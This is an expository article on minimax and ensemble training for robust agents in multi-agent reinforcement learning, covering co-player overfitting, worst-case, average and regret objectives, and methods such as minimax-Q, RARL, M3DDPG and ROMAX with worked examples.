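# Minimax and ensemble training for robust agents in multiagent reinforcement learning

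## Why agents trained together fail against strangers, and how robustness is defined

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in the same environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. An agent's co-players, the other agents in the environment, may be opponents, partners or something in between. Agents often do well with the co-players they trained with and badly with others. The two main remedies are minimax training, which pits the agent against the co-player behaviour that lowers its reward the most, and ensemble training, which trains it with many different co-players, usually to improve its average result. Both aim to make the agent "robust", a term that covers at least three different goals.

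### Markov games and self-play

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by its agents, its states, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. At each step the game is in some state $s$, and every agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, which together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The game then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and agent $i$ receives the reward $R_i(s, a, s')$. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) uses a small soccer game as an example. The state records where two players stand on a four-by-five grid and which of them has the ball, and the joint action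 is the pair of moves they choose. In many other games an agent sees only part of the state and has to act on its own observations.

An agent's policy $\pi_i$ is the rule by which it picks actions: it assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. The expected return of that policy is

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t\Big],$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all its co-players. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that makes this return as large as possible. It is best against those particular co-players and may be a poor choice against others.

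Games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, in a cooperative game everyone shares the same reward, and a general-sum game allows any mix of interests.

A learner needs co-players to train with, and the easiest to obtain are copies of itself. Training against these copies is called self-play, and it gives the agent opponents that improve as it does. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached champion level this way in the 1990s, and later systems did the same in other games by combining self-play with deep neural networks. Albrecht and colleagues note that the literature also uses "self-play" more loosely, for separate policies that learn alongside each other using the same algorithm. Overfitting to co-players occurs in both cases.

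### How agents overfit to one another

For any single agent, the co-players are part of the environment. If they follow fixed policies and everyone sees the state, the agent faces a one-player problem in which the next state has probability

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The rules of the game, $T$, stay the same, but $P$ changes whenever the co-players change. During training, $P$ changes constantly because every agent is learning at once. Lowe, Wu and colleagues describe the resulting instability in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). They also warn that an agent in a competitive game can learn a policy that looks strong because it overfits to the agent's competitors, and that this policy may fail when those competitors change their strategies.

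The formula also explains why agents fail after training. A new co-player changes the probabilities in the sum, so the agent lands in states it rarely or never visited, and actions that used to earn high reward may no longer do so. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to agents that have played only other agents and then meet people.

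In an early example, Littman trained two soccer agents against each other with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The resulting policy won 76.3% of its games against a hand-built player it had not trained against. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The policy won none of its roughly 1,200 completed games against the challenger. Its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built player, so that result was a poor guide to how it would perform against other new opponents.

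Agents can do worse with a stranger even if it was not trained to harm them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same training several times with different random seeds and then paired agents from separate runs, a procedure now called cross-play. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a light beam, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points on a small map and mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of what was going on, the score fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. In two other games on similar grids, gathering apples and walking to a destination, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that those two games require no coordination. If they are right, agents overfit to one another only to the extent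 that their rewards depend on one another's behaviour.

Agents trained as partners have the same trouble as the laser tag agents, which were rivals. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), agents that always trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one. Conventions are part of the explanation. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) observe in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play can produce highly specialised ones that do not carry over to new partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Similarly, in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two agents must pick the same card without communicating,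 and neither knows which choice the other's training favoured. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses the term "arbitrary handshake" for a strategy that depends on one specific response from the partner.

Some failures that look like clashing conventions happen because an agent saw too few states in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights a bulb whose number is even for one animal and odd for the other, and Bob has to name the animal. Bob could always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on which button Alice presses. After self-play he still fails with a new Alice, because he has only learned about the bulbs his own partner lit. A Bob who trains with an Alice that presses buttons at random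 gets a perfect score with everyone.

Gessler and colleagues then measured how much this matters in Overcooked, a cooking video game that Carroll and colleagues had adapted as a test of teamwork. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Ten agents trained by self-play in each of five kitchens. In the hardest, Counter Circuit, they averaged 163 points when paired with themselves and 59 when paired with one another. In Coordination Ring the scores were 214 and 96, while in two easier kitchens they were nearly equal. The researchers then repeated the training but started episodes from states collected in games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with itself. The gap shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, the remaining kitchen, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude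 that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states. This explanation fits the results in Forced Coordination very well, but it fits less well in Coordination Ring, where more than half the gap remained.

Free-riding is another possible cause. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) attributes failures with new partners partly to agents that learn during training to let their partners do the work. Such an agent is of little help to a partner that also free-rides.

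All of this makes a team's training score an unreliable measure of what each member has learned. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, split the score to find out. Let $F_0$ and $P_0$ be the policies of an agent and its partner before training, $F_T$ and $P_T$ their policies afterwards, and $J(F, P)$ the return when $F$ plays with $P$. The team's progress is then

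$$J(F_T, P_T) - J(F_0, P_0) = \underbrace{J(F_T, P_0) - J(F_0, P_0)}_{\text{agent's own gain}} + \underbrace{J(F_0, P_T) - J(F_0, P_0)}_{\text{partner's own gain}} + \text{fit},$$

where "fit" is whatever remains, the part that exists only when these two play together. In one navigation task the team's return rose by 1.066 while the agent's own gain was −0.119: measured with its original partner, the agent had become slightly worse.

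Luo and Li also report a collapse in Overcooked. Agents trained with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent method, scored 18.49 with their training partners but averaged only 2.99 with ten others, 9.81 points lower than with the same ten before any training. The test used Cramped Room, one of the two kitchens where Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap (259 against 257). The partners in the two experiments came from different sources, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a soup is worth 20 points, so a score of 18.49 is less than one soup per game, and the collapse is probably better evidence about agents that have barely learned to cook than about competent ones.

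### Equilibrium, maximin value and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for what a policy can count on when its co-players are unknown. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no agent can raise its own return by changing policy alone. The maximin value of agent $i$ is the highest return it can guarantee whatever the others do:

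$$v_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A policy that achieves this guarantee is a security strategy. The exploitability of any other policy is the amount by which it falls short:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_i) = v_i - \min_{\pi_{-i}} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the maximin value is 0, and a player secures it by choosing each move with probability one third. "Always rock" earns −1 against an opponent that always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. Lanctot and colleagues use a related measure for a whole set of policies, NashConv, which adds up what each agent could gain if it alone switched to a best response. NashConv is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game it equals the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities.

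In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also gives an agent its best worst-case guarantee. The opponent's gain is the agent's loss, so the opponent's best response is also the most harmful one. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the minimax solutions of such a game are exactly its Nash equilibria, and that all of them yield the same value. Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable, so two taken from separate training runs still form an equilibrium when paired. An agent that has reached equilibrium therefore earns at least its maximin value against any stranger. Littman's co-trained player was far from equilibrium, because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in his soccer game has a perfect defence.

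Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show that a human's mistake can help an agent in a zero-sum game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the zero-sum tree, the agent plans for the worst case and picks a branch where it can expect 3 points, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if the human plays well, but the human errs and both get 1.

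Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Suppose two partners each choose A or B and earn 10 points if they match and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but an agent from a training run that settled on A earns 0 with an agent from a run that settled on B. The security strategy is to flip a fair coin, which guarantees an expected 5 points with any partner, half of what a matching pair earns.

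In general-sum games, the players' security strategies may not form an equilibrium. In the textbook's game of Chicken, two drivers on a collision course each choose to stay on course or leave. If only one leaves, the driver who stays gets 7 and the one who leaves gets 2. If both leave, they get 6 each, and if both stay, they get 0. Leaving guarantees a driver at least 2, while staying guarantees only 0, so each driver's security strategy is to leave. But when both leave, either could get 7 instead of 6 by staying.

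### Three meanings of "robust"

In a one-player problem, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Littman notes that many Markov games have no such policy, because the result depends on the opponent. A designer therefore has to decide how to combine results against different co-players into one number. Here $\Sigma$ is the set of co-player policies that the agent might meet, and $J(\pi, \sigma)$ is the agent's expected return when it plays $\pi$ and its co-players play $\sigma$.

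The worst-case target is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\pi, \sigma).$$

The worst-case objective scores each policy by its return against the co-player in $\Sigma$ against which it does worst. If $\Sigma$ contains every possible policy, the highest achievable score is the maximin value. If $\Sigma$ is a finite population of co-players, the guarantee covers only that population. The objective doesn't require an estimate of how likely each co-player is, but it also doesn't measure how well the policy does against any co-player except the worst.

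The average target puts a prior $p$ on the co-players, that is, a probability of meeting each one:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, \sigma)\,].$$

Failing badly against a rare co-player barely lowers this average, and failing against one that $p$ leaves out does not lower it at all. Researchers often use such an average without stating a prior. The cross-play score of Gessler and colleagues is a mean over pairings of ten agents, so its implicit prior is the range of policies that ten runs of one training method happened to produce.

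The regret target compares the agent with what was possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \sigma) - J(\pi, \sigma) \Big].$$

The bracket is the regret, the gap between the best return possible with co-player $\sigma$ and the return the policy gets. A low score with a poor partner adds no regret if no policy could have scored higher. When Carroll and colleagues tested agents with a simulated human cook, scores dropped partly because the simulated human was a weaker cook than the agents' usual partners. To allow for that, the researchers trained a reference agent directly with the simulated human and compared the other agents with it. The self-play agents scored well below the reference agent, and that shortfall is an estimate of their regret. Measuring regret takes a lot of computation because it requires a separate best response for every co-player.

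### A worked example

The three targets can pick three different winners from the same table. Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from, may meet three opponents, and earns these rewards:

| Policy | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Greedy | 0 | 7 | 10 |

*Worst case.* Safe has the best worst case, since the lowest payoff in its row is 3, compared with 2 for Balanced and 0 for Greedy. The maximin value, which is the most the agent can guarantee when the opponent chooses among its three policies to hurt it, is therefore 3. Mixing policies at random cannot raise this value, because no policy earns more than 3 against Opponent 1. A policy's exploitability is the maximin value minus its lowest payoff, which gives 0 for Safe, 3 − 2 = 1 for Balanced, and 3 − 0 = 3 for Greedy.

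Averaged with equal weight on each opponent, Safe earns (3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3, Balanced earns (2 + 6 + 8)/3 ≈ 5.33 and Greedy earns (0 + 7 + 10)/3 ≈ 5.67. Greedy ranks first by a third of a point, but this ranking depends on the equal weights.

*Regret.* The best available rewards against the three opponents are 3, 7 and 10. Subtracting each policy's rewards from these gives:

| Policy | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Largest regret |
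|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 − 3 = 0 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 |
| Balanced | 3 − 2 = 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |
| Greedy | 3 − 0 = 3 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 3 |

Balanced has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, although it is not the best policy against any of the opponents. If the agent can randomise, it can lower its maximum expected regret further by playing Balanced with probability 3/4 and Greedy with probability 1/4. Its expected regrets against the three opponents are then 1.5, 0.75 and 1.5, and no other mixture has a maximum below 1.5.

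Choosing a target is easy here in one respect, because the table lists every opponent and every reward. A real game has too many possible co-players to list. The minimum in the worst-case formula and the best response in the regret formula each have to be found by a separate learning process, which may not reach the true answer. The designer has to choose which target to train for and then check whether training reaches it.

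## The case for training against the worst opponent

Minimax training is attractive mainly because it needs no prior over co-players. Littman explains that game theorists judge each policy by the opponent "that makes it look the worst", so the designer has to decide only which opponents are possible.

This criterion guarantees a minimum level of performance. If a policy $\pi^*$ attains the maximin value $v$ over a set of opponents $\Sigma$, then $J(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge v$ for every $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$. Its average performance is therefore also at least $v$ under every prior over $\Sigma$. The bound holds even if an adversary studies the policy before picking an opponent from $\Sigma$.

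The guarantee fails if the real opponent lies outside $\Sigma$, or if training never finds $\pi^*$. A larger $\Sigma$ covers more opponents but gives a weaker guarantee, because adding members can only lower the minimum. The methods below differ mainly in which opponents they include in $\Sigma$ and how well they find the worst one.

An agent could also keep learning after deployment and adjust to each opponent it meets. Littman replies that an opponent could then lead the agent to learn a poor policy and exploit that policy. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he grants that a sharp break between training and testing is awkward, but still finds it reasonable to want a good policy that needs no further learning. The 1994 paper already acknowledged that the minimax criterion favors conservative policies over daring ones, which later became the main criticism of minimax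 training.

### Minimax-Q

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, brought this criterion into multi-agent reinforcement learning for two-player zero-sum games. Where Q-learning keeps a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action in each state, minimax-Q also records the opponent's action $o$. When the game moves from $s$ to $s'$ and the agent receives reward $r$, the algorithm updates its estimate with learning rate $\eta$:

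$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a,o) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Q-learning would set $V(s')$ to the value of the best action in $s'$. Minimax-Q uses the most the agent can guarantee there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(s,\cdot)} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

The agent maximises over probabilities of actions, so it may randomise. A linear program finds the largest $v$ for which some set of probabilities gives the agent at least $v$ on average against every opponent action. Those probabilities become the agent's policy in that state.

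Suppose an attacker can go left or right, and each option is worth 0.8 if the defender guards the other side and 0 otherwise. Always choosing the same side has a worst case of 0. The linear program gives each side a probability of one half, so $V = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, a move that leads into this position has a target value of 0.36. Littman's soccer game has similar positions, where the player with the ball can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving.

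Littman trained two minimax-Q players for a million steps each, one against another minimax-Q learner and the other against an opponent that moved at random. They won 53.7% and 48.1% of their games against the hand-built player, respectively, while the co-trained Q-learning player won 76.3%. Against their own challengers, the minimax-Q players won 37.5% and 35.0%, while the Q-learning player won no games against its challenger. Minimax training produced policies that won less often against one particular opponent but were much harder to exploit.

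Even so, neither player had reached the maximin value. The game is fair, so a security strategy would win about half its games against any challenger. Littman concludes that learning had not yet converged, but calls the better of the two players beatable "but only barely so", which understates the weakness of a policy that lost five games in eight. The choice of training opponent should make no difference at convergence, but it does before then, because a strong opponent leads the learner into important states. The retrospective adds that an uncooperative training opponent may keep the learner in a small part of the game, and that the policy may then play very badly elsewhere. Minimax-Q's objective therefore requires no assumptions about future opponents, but the algorithm still needs a training opponent that leads it through enough of the game.

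Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later proved it. A more lasting obstacle was that the learner has to solve a linear program at every step, with a constraint for each action the opponent might take. This is practical for five moves on a grid, but a robot that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many actions.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

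A second learning agent can search for the worst case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) used this idea to train simulated robots whose physics might differ from the real world's. An error in a robot's assumed friction or mass has much the same effect as an extra force on its body. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that a policy that withstands the most damaging forces should also withstand such errors, without anyone having to list every way the simulator could be wrong.

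The robot's policy $\mu$, the protagonist, shares the simulation with an adversary policy $\nu$ that pushes on chosen points of its body, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

Here $a^1_t$ is the protagonist's action and $a^2_t$ is the adversary's. Training alternates between improving the protagonist while the adversary's policy is fixed and improving the adversary while the protagonist's policy is fixed. Both have to keep learning, because a protagonist that always faces the same adversary can overfit to it. Whether a single learning adversary avoids this problem is disputed.

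The designer limits how hard the adversary can push, and this limit serves as $\Sigma$. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning when the limit is zero, but the adversary can make the task impossible if the limit is very high. Pinto and colleagues describe their aim as improving the worst few percent of outcomes, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller percentage. In practice, the method's target therefore lies between the worst case and the average.

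They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. These are the rewards of the best policies when nothing disturbed the robot:

| Task | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
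| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Ant | 5,299 | 5,482 |

Under ordinary conditions, adversarial training raised the reward in three tasks and lowered it by about 1% in two. The policies trained with an adversary also performed better when Pinto and colleagues froze them and trained a new adversary to disturb them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also reports higher rewards for most combinations of altered mass and friction. Those tests support the central idea more directly, because the adversary had only applied forces and had never changed the robot's mass or friction.

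Alternating training is not guaranteed to reach the maximin value, and it can be unstable. The most harmful opponent may also be a poor one to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls alternating training a dominant paradigm but notes that an aggressive adversary can keep knocking a walking robot into positions from which it cannot recover, so the robot gets little experience of walking well. The paper's remedy is to weaken the attacks when the robot is already close to falling. Over five seeds of a walking task, this gave higher and less variable returns than training against an adversary without that adjustment.

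### M3DDPG

Pinto and colleagues use an adversary only during training, to stand in for unknown physics. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) apply the minimax idea to the agent's actual co-players. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, changes the co-players' actions inside the learning calculation, without training an extra adversary.

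M3DDPG extends MADDPG, a multi-agent method that Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. In MADDPG each agent $i$ has two neural networks. The actor $\mu_i$ turns the agent's own observation $o_i$ into a continuous action, such as a direction and a force. The critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ estimates the agent's return from all agents' observations, $x$, and actions. Agents use the critic only during training, so they don't need each other's observations once deployed.

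The critic learns by moving its estimate towards the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N), \qquad a'_j = \mu'_j(o'_j),$$

where $x'$ and $o'_j$ are the next observations, and $Q'_i$ and $\mu'_j$ are slowly updated copies of the networks that keep learning stable. The actor then changes its parameters $\theta_i$ in the direction that the critic rates as an improvement:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

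The other agents' actions in these formulas come from their current or recent policies, so each agent learns to respond well to the co-players it already has. Lowe and colleagues proposed training with an ensemble of policies to counter this.

#### The minimax objective

Li and colleagues instead assume that the others take whatever actions hurt agent $i$ the most. The critic's target becomes

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a'_{j \neq i}} Q'_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N), \qquad a'_i = \mu'_i(o'_i),$$

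and the actor's update uses the same kind of minimum. The agent's own action still comes from its policy. Because each target includes the worst case at the next step, the critic's values come to reflect a whole future of hostile actions.

This worst case is harsher than Littman's because the minimum is taken after the agent has chosen a definite action, as if its opponents could see the move before replying. In minimax-Q, opponents know only the probabilities of the agent's actions, so the agent can protect itself by randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors. M3DDPG also treats all co-players, including the agent's teammates, as if they were working together against it. Li and colleagues say that ideally only competitors would be treated this way, but they found that smaller changes to teammates' actions also improved the policies.

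#### One step instead of a search

A computer can find the worst action in a short list by trying them all, but it can't do this when actions are continuous. No formula gives the critic's lowest point either, because the critic is a nonlinear network whose value can rise and fall many times across the range of actions. The learner could search for a low value by taking repeated gradient steps, but it would have to redo the search at every update of every agent.

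Li and colleagues take a single step. Close to the current actions, the critic is approximately linear, and a linear function falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient. They therefore shift each other agent's action by

$$\hat\epsilon_j = -\alpha\, \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

and put $a_j + \hat\epsilon_j$ in place of the true worst action. This needs only one extra gradient calculation. The technique comes from image recognition and similar fields, where researchers train classifiers on inputs that they have altered slightly to cause mistakes.

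The size of the gradient $g$ changes during training, so a fixed $\alpha$ can make learning very unstable. Li and colleagues give two normalised versions of the step. One divides by the gradient's length, $-\alpha\, g/\lVert g \rVert$, so that the step always has length $\alpha$. The other also multiplies by the length of the action, $-\alpha \lVert a_j \rVert\, g/\lVert g \rVert$, so that a small action does not get a disproportionately large step.

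In this example, the opponent's action is the single number 0.50, the gradient is +2.0, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Because the gradient is positive, raising the action would help the agent, so the harmful change is to lower it. The last column shows the result for a gradient ten times as large.

| Version | Shift | New action | New action if gradient is +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised | −0.20 | 0.30 | −1.50 |
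| Divided by gradient length | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Also scaled by action | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When $\alpha$ is 0, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A very small $\alpha$ keeps the imagined opponents close to the real ones, so the policy can end up far from a minimax solution. If $\alpha$ is too large, the linear approximation breaks down and the agents may fail to learn. Li and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by trial. *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on multi-agent systems, still uses M3DDPG as a baseline defence and sets the step to 0.001. With a gradient of length one, that step would move the opponent's action only from 0.50 to 0.499, which is too small a change to represent a worst case.

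#### The tests

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games from a simple two-dimensional "particle world", each with a team of normal agents and one adversary:

- *Covert communication.* Alice sends Bob a message, encoded with a key that the two share, while Eve tries to read it.
- *Keep-away.* Two agents try to reach a landmark and push the adversary away from it.
- *Physical deception.* Two agents know which of two landmarks is the target. The adversary does not, so they spread out to hide it.
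- *Predator-prey.* Three slow agents chase a faster adversary around obstacles.

They first played M3DDPG against MADDPG in both roles, using the same 2,500 starting configurations for every match. In all four games, the normal team scored highest when M3DDPG had trained it and MADDPG had trained its adversary. It scored lowest when the methods were swapped.

The other test resembled Littman's challengers. Li and colleagues froze the normal agents and trained a new adversary from scratch, using the negative of the normal agents' reward. They had to change the adversary's reward because these games are not zero-sum, so an adversary trained on its usual reward might not learn the most damaging policy. After the adversary's training converged, M3DDPG agents still earned a higher reward than MADDPG agents in every game.

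In these results, worst-case perturbations improved on plain MADDPG, but the comparison left out MADDPG's ensemble version, so it doesn't show that the perturbations are better than an ensemble. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a single gradient step finds only a local worst case, and that their agents may behave poorly against opponents with drastically different strategies. In the worked example, the step moves the opponent's action down from 0.50. If the most damaging action were 0.90, on the far side of a hump in the critic's estimate, M3DDPG would not find it.

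### ROMAX

The single step also undermines the guarantee, because the critic's value at the action it finds is at least as high as the true minimum. Sun, Kim and How (2021) point out in *ROMAX* that M3DDPG therefore maximises an upper bound on the worst case, which need not raise the worst case itself. Repeating the step might find a lower value, but it would bring back the computationally demanding inner search.

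ROMAX works from the other side and computes a lower bound. The critic consists of many simple units that each output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. This function has a kink at zero, and thousands of kinks together make the minimum hard to find. If $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, ROMAX replaces the exact output $x$ with three linear conditions:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

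For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, an input of 0 should give 0, but the relaxed unit may output anything up to 0.75. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, as well as others, so its minimum $\bar Q_i$ is never above the real minimum. All the conditions are linear, so $\bar Q_i$ is the solution of a linear program. By raising $\bar Q_i$, the agent raises a lower bound on the critic's value for every co-player action in the permitted range.

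Early in training the gap between $\bar Q_i$ and the real minimum can be large, so ROMAX maximises a mixture of the ordinary value and the bound:

$$(1-\kappa_i)\, Q_i + \kappa_i\, \bar Q_i, \qquad 0 \le \kappa_i \le 1.$$

The method has no step size to tune, which Sun and colleagues regard as its main advantage, and each iteration took only 1.08 times as long as with MADDPG. It does need a radius, because the permitted range is a small ball around the co-players' current actions. The certificate therefore covers only opponents whose actions stay within that ball, and it applies to the critic's estimate of the return, which may differ from the return in the game.

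Sun and colleagues compared the three methods in predator-prey and physical deception. They trained five versions of each team per method and played teams from different methods against one another. To get an overall score, they added up each method's rewards per step against all three methods in both roles:

| Game | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −2.187 | −1.533 | −0.053 |
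| Physical deception | −1.463 | −1.552 | −0.805 |

ROMAX came first in both games, but M3DDPG came last in physical deception. Against MADDPG adversaries, M3DDPG's normal agents earned 0.248 per step and MADDPG's earned 0.482, whereas Li and colleagues had found M3DDPG's agents ahead. Sun and colleagues suspect that M3DDPG's step size, tuned for one task, does not suit another.

The scores also look like ordinary overfitting. M3DDPG's agents earned 0.467 against adversaries trained with their own method, but lost almost half that reward against MADDPG's adversaries. MADDPG's agents lost slightly more than half when they faced M3DDPG's adversaries, falling from 0.482 to 0.225. Training against small changes to familiar opponents' actions apparently did little to prepare M3DDPG's agents for unfamiliar opponents.

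Sun and colleagues also froze the prey in predator-prey and trained new predators to catch it. ROMAX's prey kept the highest reward, while M3DDPG's did about as well as MADDPG's. Li and colleagues instead froze the predators and trained a new prey, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, M3DDPG's advantage over MADDPG seems to depend on the game, the role and the tuning.

### Distributionally robust Markov games

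Much of the recent theory of worst-case multi-agent learning concerns distributionally robust Markov games. In these games, the agents know the transition probabilities $T$ only approximately, for example because they come from a simulator. Agent $i$ considers every distribution of next states within some distance $\rho_i$ of the simulator's:

$$\mathcal{P}_i(s, a) = \{\, q : \mathrm{TV}(q,\, T(\cdot \mid s, a)) \le \rho_i \,\}.$$

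TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the radius $\rho_i$ is 0.1. In the worst case, 0.1 of probability moves from the good state to the bad one, and the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.4. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) notes that with a radius of zero, the model is an ordinary Markov game.

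In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its own worst case by changing only its own policy. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it with the opponents' policies held fixed, so the worst case covers changes in the dynamics but not in the opponents' behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction, describing M3DDPG as protection against changes in other agents' policies "rather than in the transition kernel". In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent already minimises the agent's reward, so the worst case can include both the opponent and the dynamics. With more agents or mixed interests, a robust equilibrium gives no guarantee against an unfamiliar agent that doesn't follow it.

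Li and colleagues remark that, from one agent's point of view, a change in an opponent's action is a special kind of disturbance to the dynamics. But the usual uncertainty set has a separate entry for each joint action. If an opponent switches from braking to accelerating, the game moves to another entry, whose next states may be completely different, and a radius of 0.1 around the first entry does not protect against the switch.

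*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses a set that comes closer to covering opponents. It averages the transitions over the other agents' expected actions, which gives the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_i)$ that a single agent experiences, and then allows deviations from that average. The set covers a co-player's change of policy if the change shifts the average by less than the set's radius. The protection is only partial, because the co-player's actions can also change the agent's reward directly.

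Most work in 2025 and 2026 is about how much experience agents need to learn a robust equilibrium. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625. Wang shows why a learner cannot simply pool them. Suppose $\rho_i = 1/2$, and two equally likely joint actions lead to a state worth 0 and a state worth 1. The worst-case values of the two joint actions are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If the learner averages the transitions first, it gets an even chance of either state, and the worst-case value is 0.

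An earlier algorithm avoided this error by estimating every joint action separately, and so needed a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of agent $i$'s actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, with $\rho$ the smallest radius of any agent. Wang's algorithm draws a batch of next states for whichever joint action the agents happen to play, and needs about

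$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $A_*$ is the largest number of actions of any one agent. The exponential term is gone, but the other powers are higher. With five actions per agent, $H = D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Wang's bound becomes the smaller one at twelve agents, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

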